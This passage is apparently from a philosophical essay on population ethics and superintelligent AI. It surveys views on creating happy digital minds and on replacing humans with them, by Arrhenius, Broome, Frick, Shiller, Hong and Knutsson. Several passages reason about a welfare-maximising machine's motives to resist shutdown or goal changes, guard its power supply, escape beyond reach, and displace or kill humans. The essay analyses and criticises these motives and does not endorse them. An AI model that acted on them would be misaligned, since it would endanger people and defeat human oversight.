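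So P is at least as good as Q, Q as R, R as S and S as T, yet T is better than P. Larger numbers of people give the same circle. The total view avoids the circle by ranking T above S, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view, Ng's view and a critical-level view with a level of 5 rank R above Q, and Sider's formula ranks Q above P. A rule that always gives priority to the worst-off person ranks S above R.

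A later theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011), shows that even a theory that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion cannot satisfy five modest conditions. One condition, which replaces the ban on that conclusion, requires roughly that adding some number of excellent lives be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. The total view fails this condition too, since it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

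Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a ranking that avoids both conclusions by adding two quantities. The first is a sum of everyone's welfare, adjusted to favour the worse off and compressed so that it never passes a fixed ceiling. The second is a kind of geometric mean that drops to zero if anyone has a welfare of zero or less. The drawback is that adding one person with zero welfare to a flourishing population can be a loss that no improvement in the others' lives could make up for.

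Sakamoto's ranking would be little help to a superintelligence in the actual world, where some people have already had lives with welfare below zero. If the ranking includes them, the geometric mean is zero whatever the superintelligence does. The ceiling then doesn't affect the order of outcomes. The adjusted sum alone determines that order, so a large enough number of new lives barely worth living would be better than any given number of excellent ones. This fits Spears and Budolfson's argument in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate ranking implies some instance of a repugnant conclusion.

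### Writing a population ethics into a machine

People can hold conflicting views about population without ever having to choose between them, but a machine that maximises a single objective needs a complete ranking of populations, and every such ranking violates at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that learning the objective from people does not solve the problem. If people compare the five populations two at a time, their answers may well form the same circle, and any ranking the machine derives from them will contradict at least one answer. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare does not work either, because a rate that suits today's population could give the average almost no influence in a much larger one.

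Eckersley recommends that machines making high-stakes decisions leave some comparisons open. They must leave at least two open in each circle, because if a machine were undecided only between S and T, the other four comparisons would still imply that T is better than P and that P is at least as good as Q, R and S, so T would have to be better than S. Arrhenius doubts that leaving comparisons open is justified if welfare is all that matters, since it is unclear why excellent lives could not be compared with barely good ones. He finds it more plausible if other values, such as liberty, also count.

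The machine could instead assign probabilities to the comparisons. Eckersley proves that in a circle of n steps, at least one condition must have at least a 1/n chance of being violated. For the five populations above, that minimum is 20%. In either case, the machine still needs a rule for acting when it is undecided. It could wait, ask people, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better. Asking people seems safest, though their answers may repeat the original conflict.

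Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful machine that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while a machine that is uncertain of its objective will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty would restrain a machine only where the theories it was considering disagreed, and the total, average and critical-level views can all favour replacing humans with happier minds.

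## Whether there is any reason to create a happy mind

The total, average and critical-level views disagree about which new lives make the world better, but on all three some do. Many people would deny that adding happy people makes the world better at all. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for this attitude: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If Narveson is right, premise 1 is false, and a superintelligence would not make the world worse by declining to create new happy minds.

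Public policy usually follows the slogan. Safer roads save people who go on to have children and grandchildren, and those descendants generally have far more welfare in total than the people saved. Yet Broome knows of no economist who has counted the descendants' welfare when valuing road safety. A shortage of resources would not justify leaving it out, because the people whom safer roads keep alive also use resources, and nobody thinks that is a reason to let them die.

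### People who exist and people who might

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a strict version, on which we have duties only to existing people, from weaker versions that give existing people extra weight. A superintelligence that followed the strict version would have no duty to create digital minds, and would have a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist.

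A weaker version might not protect humans at all. In the earlier case, digital minds got 120 times as much welfare as humans from the same energy. A machine that gave existing people's welfare 100 times the weight of new minds' welfare would still spend that energy on new minds. It would favour humans only if that multiple were more than 120.

The strict version gives more protection to humans but none to minds that do not exist yet. Under it, a company that could make existing people slightly richer by creating a million miserable digital workers would have no reason not to, until the workers existed.

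Someone could extend the strict version to future people who will exist whatever we do, but it would still rule out some policies that lead to much better lives. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now but would lead to much better lives for the trillions who exist from two centuries onwards. The policy would also change when and how people conceive children, so those trillions would be different people from the ones who would exist without it. If we reject the policy, future people may have harder lives, but the policy would not have been better for them, because they would never have been born under it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The policy makes eight billion people worse off and nobody better off than they would otherwise have been, so the extended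 version implies that we should reject it. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to abandon a strict view because of what it implies about climate change.

A superintelligence would face the problem constantly. Suppose it can run one of two programs, a mind with a lifetime welfare of 10 or a different mind with 90. Whichever it runs, the other mind never exists, so neither choice is worse for anyone and the machine has no reason to prefer the happier mind. Its arrival would also change which humans met and when they had children, and therefore who was born. A strict person-affecting view would still protect people alive today but, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it would give no reason to avoid creating super-beneficiaries for the sake of later generations, who would not have existed otherwise.

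### The trouble with neutrality

Broome shares the intuition behind Narveson's slogan but thinks it cannot be true of how good outcomes are. Suppose we could add Cain to a world that contains only Adam and Eve, without affecting either of them. Adding him would be bad if his life would be miserable, and some people think it would be good if his life would be superb. A wide range of lives in between seem neutral. Suppose that lives at wellbeing levels 1 and 2 are both in this range, and that "neutral" means "equally good". Then, as with Huemer's lives at 5 and 10, both worlds with Cain would be exactly as good as the world without him, so they would be as good as each other. But the world with Cain at 2 is plainly better than the world with Cain at 1.

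So at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense. If that level is zero, premise 1 is true. If it is higher, something like a critical-level view is true, and new lives above that level still make the world better.

Defenders of neutrality can reply that the world without Cain is incomparable with the worlds that include him, rather than equally good. Broome borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. Neither choice seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal, since a small improvement to one would not make it the better choice. If the world without Cain is incomparable with both worlds that include him, the world with Cain at 2 can still be better than the world with Cain at 1.

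This reply has a drawback when adding someone comes with a loss to someone else. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) illustrates the drawback with these worlds, where 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C is better than B, because Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1, and everyone ends up equal. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But A and B are incomparable, so A is not better than C. Yet C differs from A only in that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and Cain exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because adding Cain cancels out Eve's loss.

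Larger additions can cancel larger losses. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam's and Eve's welfare falls from 30 and 40 to 3 each, a hundred new people are created with welfare of 3, and the result is still not worse. He admits that the reasoning is less secure here, because it assumes that small gains to a hundred people outweigh huge losses to two. If it holds, a superintelligence could reduce every human to bare subsistence, create enough moderately happy minds, and leave the world no worse. Neutrality would then protect humanity much less than the slogan suggests.

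Broome draws a similar conclusion about global warming, which will kill tens of millions of people but also change the size of the population for centuries. On this view it is probably neither good nor bad. He finds this absurd and gives up the intuition. Rabinowicz replies that adding someone can make the world neither better nor worse without being something we can ignore. He also argues that Broome's own theory is no more decisive. Broome proposes a critical level but thinks its exact position is vague. In the example with a hundred newcomers, a level of 1 gives the original world a value of 68 and the new one 204, while a level of 3 gives them 64 and 0. If the level could be anywhere between 1 and 3, Broome cannot say which world is better either. This reply is fair, but the slogan was useful because it let people leave new lives out of the calculation, and Rabinowicz's version does not.

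Rabinowicz also has to explain why the worlds are incomparable, since adding Cain involves no conflict of values like the one between the student's patriotism and his love for his mother. His explanation begins with the idea that one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and that in some cases it may be reasonable to prefer either.

Broome thinks part of the intuition might still hold as a claim about duty. A couple may be able to make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong if they choose not to. In that case premise 1 is true, and the mistake is in premise 4, that one ought to bring about the best outcome.

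### The procreation asymmetry

Almost everyone thinks we have reason not to create miserable people. The procreation asymmetry combines this view with the claim that we have no reason, or much less, to create happy ones. Narveson first combined the two claims in 1967, according to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*. Each is plausible alone, but it is hard to explain why a child's future misery would count against having her when her future happiness would not count in favour.

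According to *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay that criticises Frick's view, many philosophers regard *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) as offering the best explanation of the asymmetry. Frick thinks our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing, and he rejects the idea that welfare is something to promote, as a collector might want there to be more good paintings. He compares our reasons to give people good lives with our reasons to keep promises. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help, but you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. You do have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break.

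The central principle in this account is that we have a reason to make sure that, if someone exists, her life goes well. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) call this principle "wide-scope" in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*. A superintelligence could comply by creating a happy mind or by creating none, and would fail only if it created a mind whose life went badly. It would have no duty to create minds, a strong duty not to create miserable ones, and a duty to look after any it did create.

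Frick claims his account also handles the non-identity problem. Accepting it doesn't require indifference to human extinction. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) explores the idea that humanity has a value of its own, which would give us reason to sustain it without any duty to maximise the number of happy lives.

Critics doubt the comparison with promises. Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed parallels fail, and that we could act for people's own sake and still have reason to create them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick uses the term "state-regarding reasons" in two senses. The cases also differ, because your friend would gain just as much from your help if you had never promised it, whereas a happy person could not have had her life without someone creating her. Frick can answer that, before she exists, there is nobody who lacks anything. Whether that answer is enough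 is much the same question as whether premise 1 is true.

One can reject Frick's explanation and still accept the asymmetry. Aaron defends it on other grounds in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023). In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explains how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing, even though a happy life is not better for her than never existing. He relies on the idea that some goods are valuable only under certain conditions, which he first applies to the badness of an early death.

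### When some of the new minds would suffer

A superintelligence could never be certain that every mind it created would be happy. Suppose it could create a million minds and expected 999,000 of them to have a welfare of 10 and the other 1,000 to have −50. The happy lives would contain 9,990,000 units of welfare and the miserable ones −50,000, so the project would be worthwhile on the total view. If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count in full, the project is a loss of 50,000, and making the happy minds happier or adding more of them would not reduce that loss. On that view, the machine would have a duty to create no minds if any of them would suffer.

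The same reasoning seems to forbid having children, since any child might turn out to have a miserable life. Nebel considers this anti-natalist conclusion, that it is wrong to bring people into existence, as an objection to his view. A defender of the asymmetry could avoid it by holding that happy lives can make up for miserable ones but otherwise give no reason to create anyone. It would then be permissible to create the million minds, but not required.

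Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, tries to build the asymmetry into a complete theory of choice under uncertainty. His principles turn a choice with uncertain outcomes into one where the outcomes are known, and a choice that affects many people into one that affects a single person. The decision about a million minds might then resemble the decision to have a child with a 99.9% chance of a happy life and a 0.1% chance of a miserable one, which is roughly the kind of risk most parents take.

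If happy lives can make up for miserable ones, a superintelligence may have a duty to create some happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Thomas, describe a version of the asymmetry on which we must ensure that the future's total welfare is above zero. Suppose the total would otherwise be −1,000 and each new mind would have a welfare of 5. The machine's duty would end once it had created 201 minds. This is far less demanding than creating as many happy minds as possible, unless there is an enormous amount of suffering to make up for. If most wild animals have negative welfare, which is disputed, the machine might need to create a vast number of happy minds.

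### Whether happiness can make up for torment

It is harder to accept that happy lives make up for miserable ones when the misery is extreme. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that two plausible claims lead to a striking result:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many happy lives we add, adding enough slightly bad lives as well would make the world worse.

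Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice do not change which option is better.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and so on. For any number of tortured lives, some number of slightly bad lives would be at least as bad, which contradicts the claim about torture. The same argument works for any number in place of a thousand, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh a trillion happy lives, and one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the trillion happy lives too.

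If this is right, it seems better for sentient life to end, because somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life that bad. Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He suggests that the suffering required might be so extreme that we cannot be sure anyone will ever experience it, though a superintelligence running Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds could hardly rely on that. He adds that we cannot infer what to do from a claim about which outcome is better. In a podcast interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, he said he still suspects that human extinction would be very bad, though these arguments should perhaps make us less certain of it.

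Defenders of the total view can reject the claim about torture. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000 and a slightly bad one has a value of −1, then 1,001 slightly bad lives are worse than one tortured life, and enough of them are worse than any given number of tortured lives. Many people find this as hard to believe as the original Repugnant Conclusion. One could instead hold that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of slightly bad ones. Saying that some populations are incomparable would not help much, because Mogensen can still show that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness.

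Classical negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering matters, leads to extinction more directly. A superintelligence that followed it would have a reason to end all sentient life as soon as possible, making it as dangerous to humans as one with the goal of filling the universe with happy minds. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the interview, reports that negative utilitarians do not generally favour working towards extinction. One reason is that they think it far more important to prevent futures in which somebody deliberately creates suffering on a cosmic scale.

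### Reasons not to create super-beneficiaries

A person can oppose creating super-beneficiaries without being neutral about happy lives or giving special weight to suffering. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings with greater moral status or potential for well-being, because such beings could have a stronger claim to scarce resources than humans. This matters particularly to someone with a strict person-affecting view, on which super-beneficiaries count for nothing while they are merely possible but in full once they exist. On that view, people who want to keep their resources should object before anyone creates the first super-beneficiary.

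Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, grants that on a utilitarian view we may have some duty to create AI superbeneficiaries, but argues that stronger reasons override it. Conklin adapts an anti-natalist argument about climate change, that people ought to have fewer children because population growth threatens humanity's survival. Conklin thinks digital minds would threaten their own survival as well as ours. Their hardware would wear out and need replacing with rare minerals, and people struggle to recycle even glass, so recycling could not be relied on. A duty to keep creating more of them would use up the minerals faster. Their energy use would contribute to climate change, and fires, floods and earthquakes could destroy the computers and power grids they depend on.

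This is a good reason for a government not to mass-produce digital minds with present technology. It is a weaker reason for a superintelligence that could recycle efficiently and mine other planets. Even on Earth, it may limit how fast minds are created more than how many are created in the end. A machine trying to create as many happy lives as possible over the whole future would already have a reason not to exhaust its materials or wreck its power supply.

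### The risk of suffering on a vast scale

Some writers who prioritise reducing suffering worry about expansion itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compares space settlement by AI with factory farming, which greatly increased the number of farmed animals and so the amount of suffering humans cause. A superintelligence with the goal of creating many sentient minds might misjudge how happy they were. Its goal might cover only their existence and not their experiences, as the headcount goal does. Even if it got nearly everything right, it could still cause immense suffering if a small proportion of the minds went wrong.

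The machine could also cause suffering in minds that it created for other purposes. It might use sentient workers to build its computers. It might also simulate evolution on other planets to learn how common aliens are, and these simulations could repeat millions of years of animal suffering many times. It could end up at war with another civilisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects most future suffering to come from a few unlikely scenarios that go extremely badly, much as a few very large wars have caused most war deaths. Someone who accepts this could oppose an expansionist goal even if it would probably turn out well.

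The natural reply is that well-designed minds need not suffer. Conklin notes that pain signals bodily damage to an animal's brain, whereas a mind spread across millions of devices could lose many of them without much harm and might have no use for pain. The blissful minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe would be another example. If designers could reliably make such minds, creating one might be less risky for the mind than having a child is for the child.

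This reply is strongest for minds created for the sake of their own happiness. It is less reassuring about workers and simulated animals. A machine with the headcount goal would remove their pain only if doing so saved resources. Designers who can create extraordinary bliss may also be able to create misery beyond anything a human could feel. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility and recommend measures to prevent it, even if those measures somewhat disadvantage humans.

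Copying a mind multiplies the effects of both good design and mistakes. If designers could confirm that one mind was happy, they could run a billion copies in the same conditions with some confidence that those would be happy too. But if the original was suffering in a way its behaviour did not reveal, all the copies would suffer as well.

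## Whether humans may be replaced by happier minds

Even if designers can make reliably happy digital minds, and creating them makes the world better, people would limit how many could be made, because people use energy and matter that could run computers instead.

### Why the goal threatens people

Eight billion human bodies use about 800 billion watts of food energy. At 10 watts per mind, the figure implied by Bostrom's 2003 estimate, the same energy would run 80 billion digital minds. People also need a living planet, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, could run 17 million billion minds if solar panels caught all of it. That sunlight is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone and still run almost as many minds. But if its goal is to maximise the total, it has no reason to accept even a small loss without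 a gain in return.

People might also switch the machine off or change its goal, which gives it a stronger motive to act against them. If the machine expects to run 10³⁸ minds, a one-in-a-trillion chance that people will stop it is an expected loss of 10²⁶ minds, billions of times more than the Earth's sunlight could support. The machine could remove this threat without killing anyone, by guarding its power supply or spreading to planets nobody could reach. It would also have a reason to keep people alive as long as it needed them to run its power stations and chip factories.

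In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) describes several ways a machine with utilitarian values could cause human extinction. It might more or less ignore people and use up what they need to live. It might also use their bodies as raw material or fuel, or kill them to stop them interfering.

Humanity could also end without anyone being killed or dying earlier. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to almost nobody after 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

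Economic displacement is harder to classify. If competition from digital minds pushed wages below the price of food, some people would starve and others would decide not to have children, even though nobody had attacked them or tried to end the human species.

### Nozick's utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster is a being that always gains more from resources than anyone else would. Suppose a starving woman would gain 100 units of welfare from a loaf of bread, while the monster, which has already eaten a thousand loaves, would gain 1,000. If we maximise total welfare, we give the monster the loaf, and then the next one, until everyone else has starved. Nozick took this as a refutation of utilitarianism.

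Utilitarians usually favour the hungry because a loaf does less good to someone who is full. That reasoning doesn't favour humans over a "utility monster", a being whose benefit from each extra resource never diminishes. Utilitarians can reply that nobody can really imagine a being whose life is millions of times better than ours, so our intuitions about it are unreliable.

This reply is weaker when the monster is a crowd of minds instead of a single one. We can easily imagine a mind as happy as a contented person, and a million such minds might run on the resources one person uses. But the crowd also makes the utilitarian answer more attractive, since giving the loaf to a million contented minds seems less like feeding a glutton and more like helping many instead of a few.

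The monster already exists and can go hungry, whereas most digital minds will not exist unless someone creates them. A person could therefore think the monster should get the bread and still see no reason to replace humanity.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's argument for replacement does not require anyone to maximise anything. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues roughly as follows:

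1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires, so artificial lives can be much better than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and artificial minds would make better use of them.
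4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So, once such minds are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller calls the fourth premise the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it to a less controversial principle, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Most people who object to global warming accept something like this, even though many victims of the warming would never have been born without the activities that caused it.

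A critic could say that it is wrong to lower the welfare of future people but not wrong to fail to raise it. Shiller replies that a choice that determines who will exist does not raise or lower any particular person's welfare. A rule against lowering welfare can then only forbid choosing the population with less of it, and this applies to keeping humans instead of happier successors just as it does to pollution. He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future do some harm. If we counted the harm but not the benefits, we might have to reject policies that do far more good than harm.

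The critic might also say that pollution makes the future worse than it was going to be, whereas replacement would make it better. Shiller doubts that there is any good way to say how the future was going to go when so much depends on our choice. In this case, though, it seems fairly clear that people will go on having children unless something stops them.

The argument has wider appeal than the total view because it does not assume that there is any reason to add happy beings to the world. It assumes that somebody will live in the future and concerns only who that should be. Shiller compares this with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the same reasoning favours the artificial child. But many parents want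 a child of their own, not just someone who will have a good life. The comparison also gives no reason to create a successor if the alternative is to create nobody.

Shiller claims that replacing ourselves with artificial descendants would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. He does not defend forcing replacement on living people or propose suicide. Humans could die out if people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or if each human generation were much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have human children anyway.

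These limits would not constrain a machine that maximised total welfare. If it left the Earth to people for a thousand years while their numbers dwindled, it would forgo about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ years of digital life. Killing the eight billion people alive today would lose perhaps 320 billion years of human life. Waiting would therefore lose about 50 million times as many years, and would produce more welfare only if a year of digital life were worth almost nothing compared with a year of human life.

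### Objections to Shiller

One objection is that human failings make our lives better. Success means more when we might have failed, and a person who could have anything at once might be happy but lead a meaningless life. Shiller grants this, but replies that designers could give the new minds whatever imperfections improve a life, such as mortality, a tendency to gamble, or insecurities that make them keep failing at love. Evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate financial stability later.

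We could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to design good minds from scratch than to repair human bodies and brains, in which genes and environment interact in very complicated ways. Even perfected humans would need food and space. This reply depends on efficiency, so it is much weaker against people gradually becoming digital, which could remove most of their extra need for resources.

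A third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller replies that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He also suggests that a large artificial population could use part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature. If the human species has some special value, a few small communities might be enough to preserve that value. With this last reply he no longer defends complete extinction, though almost all resources would still go to artificial minds.

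In a footnote he describes a stronger thesis, that we should end all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial minds. He finds it about as plausible. Doing this would end the suffering of wild animals but conflict with letting part of the Earth return to nature.

Shiller identifies three ways to reject his argument. A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, find something valuable in humans that nothing else could replace, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He considers doubts about whether we could know that artificial minds exist very reasonable, but warns that a better understanding of consciousness may remove them. These doubts are still a good reason to wait, because if the benefits of replacement would last for millions of years, comparatively little would be lost by spending a century checking that the new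 minds feel something.

The fifth premise is also doubtful. Many people would consider the loss of grandchildren, and of humanity itself, very bad even if the end were peaceful and comfortable.

### Replacing people one at a time

Many theories on which only welfare matters also favour replacement. In 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong tested them with a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement. On this principle, replacing one happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare, makes a population better. He assumes the ten minds would use the same resources as the human. If every such swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, a world with no humans is better than any mixture of humans and digital minds.

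The table applies four views to 100 humans with a welfare of 100 each. Every digital mind has a welfare of 10,000. A prioritarian view gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, here by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare.

| View | 100 humans | 50 humans and 500 digital minds | 1,000 digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 5,005,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Average | 100 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
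| Prioritarian | 1,000 | 50,500 | 100,000 |
| Critical-level, with the level at 10 | 9,000 | 4,999,500 | 9,990,000 |

Prioritarians give less weight to the digital minds' extra happiness, but each new mind still adds value. Ignoring welfare above the best human level would not rule out replacing humans either, because ten minds at that level are still better than one.

On a critical-level view, the swap makes things worse only if the critical level is above 11,100. At that level, even the digital minds' lives count as losses, so an empty world would be better than either population. Variable-value views do not favour keeping humans either. Once there were many happy digital minds, adding a human would lower average welfare and add little other value, so on these views it would make the world worse even if the human used no resources.

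A strict person-affecting view rejects replacing humans with happier minds, because the new minds would not otherwise have existed and are therefore no better off. But if the replacement prevents a future human from being born, the world isn't worse for her either, and the view treats the two populations as incomparable. Hong wants a theory on which a world that has lost all its humans is worse.

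### Giving priority to groups

Hong proposes group prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to groups with less total welfare instead of to worse-off individuals. In one of his examples, a reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each, while a shopping mall would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each but wipe the bears out. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would still save the bears. The usual explanation is that biodiversity has a value of its own, but Hong's explanation is that benefits matter more when they go to the group with less total welfare.

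If humans have a total welfare of H and digital minds have D, the value of the population is

V = g(H) + g(D),

where g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If humans receive x per cent and digital minds y per cent, and g is the square root, we need to maximise √x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100. The value is highest when y is 1,000 times x, which gives humans about 0.1%. If the Earth's resources were all there was to divide, that might support eight million people at today's standard of living.

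If g is a logarithm, the value is log x + log y + log 1,000. The last term, which comes from the efficiency of digital minds, is the same however we divide the resources, so the best division is half each. A function that levels off faster, such as −1 divided by a group's welfare, would give humans about 97% of the resources. Hong's argument for favouring the worse-off group does not determine which function to choose, so it could support almost any share for humans.

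The view also depends on how we divide individuals into groups. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and digital minds are a single group, it becomes something like the total view. Both of those views favour replacement. Hong suggests that a division is more likely to matter morally if it helps explain very large differences in welfare, as the division between humans and digital minds would but a division by surname would not.

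Counting groups separately can also make oppression seem to improve the world. If a group's value is the square root of its welfare, a single group with 1,000 units has a value of about 32. If people began to oppress those who were bald, and the two resulting groups had 500 units and just under 500 units, the total value would be almost 45. Hong avoids this result by treating populations made up of different groups as incomparable, so forming a new group never makes the world better. But it never makes the world worse either, even when people form the group by oppressing others.

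This leaves humans vulnerable to a superintelligence that designs many kinds of minds. With a logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so humans would get half the resources alongside one kind of digital mind but only 1% alongside 99 kinds. Hong thinks we could not turn every new mind into a separate group, because we would have to treat each one completely differently. But a superintelligence might have little difficulty creating 99 kinds with vastly different levels of welfare, and on Hong's view creating them would not make the world worse.

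Hong also counts what past members of a group enjoyed or suffered. He thinks this helps explain why a people who suffered oppression may still deserve reparations after catching up. But about 100 billion humans have already lived, so the first digital minds would belong to the group with less total welfare. The theory would favour them until their total caught up, which might not take long.

Hong also acknowledges that his view can favour a privileged few. If a handful of wealthy royals live alongside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living but contain more welfare in total, the view may prefer adding one mediocre royal life to doubling everyone else's welfare. He could avoid this by measuring a group's welfare in a way that gives less weight to the number of people in it, but he is willing to accept it for the sake of human survival.

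Hong says the only way to find out which groups matter is to consider who we think should receive what. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that humans should receive any share.

### Killing for the greater good

Hong keeps premise 4, that one ought to bring about the best outcome, but changes which outcome counts as best. Someone who believes in a right not to be killed for the greater good rejects premise 4 instead. Most people think it would be wrong for a sheriff to frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if the riot would kill several people.

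This right need not be absolute. The sheriff might be justified if a million people would otherwise die. That exception need not extend to replacing eight billion people with 10³⁸ happy minds, because the million people will die if the sheriff does nothing, whereas nobody will suffer or die if a superintelligence does not create more minds. A person can hold that rights may give way to prevent a disaster but not to create additional happiness. Knutsson similarly suggests that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and that creating happier beings does not seem enough to justify it.

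Rights would forbid a machine to kill people or sterilise them by force, but people could still choose to stop having children, and no one has a right to be born. It is less clear whether rights would forbid economic displacement, because a right not to be killed may not include a right to affordable food. A machine that bought all the farmland at the market price could starve people without attacking anyone. Preventing this would require a right to enough resources to live on. Digital minds might have the same rights once they existed, in which case people could not delete them to get the farmland back.

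People could also violate rights by risking other people's lives. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarians release powerful AIs anyway because they expect them to create far more welfare. If this created a 1% risk of human extinction, the expected number of deaths would be about 80 million. Those responsible might hope that everyone survived, but they would still have overridden the vote and endangered everyone alive.

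### Utilitarian replies

A common objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should aim only to reduce suffering, is that it implies someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, faces an objection at least as strong. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare is slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

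Under traditional utilitarianism, killing humans and replacing them with happier beings could be right even if it increased suffering. Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 50 of suffering without the replacement, and 1,000 and 500 with it. Traditional utilitarianism favours the killing because the balance rises from 50 to 500, while negative utilitarianism opposes it because suffering increases tenfold. Knutsson concludes that a traditional utilitarian cannot reject the negative version on these grounds without explaining why replacement is less objectionable. He sympathises more with the negative version, partly because he does not believe that experiences are ever better than neutral. But one can accept his comparison and reject both theories.

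A utilitarian can accept that replacement would be right. Tännsjö, who defends the Repugnant Conclusion, has written hopefully about wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing people to make room for them. Someone who thinks such killing is justified if it increases total welfare could say that our horror at it evolved for other situations and is a poor guide here. But it is hard to see why the belief that happiness is good would be more trustworthy than the belief that killing everyone is wrong.

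Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results. Utilitarians gain from cooperating with people who have other values, and an attack could go wrong. If attacking people raised the chance of failure by one in a billion, a machine that hoped to run 10³⁸ minds would lose 10²⁹ of them in expectation, far more than it could gain by taking over the Earth. But by the same arithmetic, the machine would do better to attack if leaving people alone were more dangerous. And once it was too powerful for people to threaten, whether or not it attacked, it would again have a reason to take their resources.

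Knutsson also describes an argument from decision theory. In a universe large enough to contain many similar agents, a machine's decision to kill everyone would be evidence that those agents were making equally ruthless choices, some of which the machine might consider terrible. This could reduce the expected value of killing everyone, but the argument depends on speculative claims about distant agents, which a machine might reject.

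Some utilitarians argue that people do the most good by following ordinary moral rules, because they make mistakes when calculating the consequences of each act. On this view, a good person's character would keep her from killing everyone. Knutsson objects that utilitarianism still counts the killing as right if it has the best results, and that calculation might be appropriate when the stakes are so high. A superintelligence might also calculate well enough not to need the rules. But its makers would have more reason to insist on the rules, since they would have to decide in advance whether to trust its calculations.

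### Whether it matters who inherits the future

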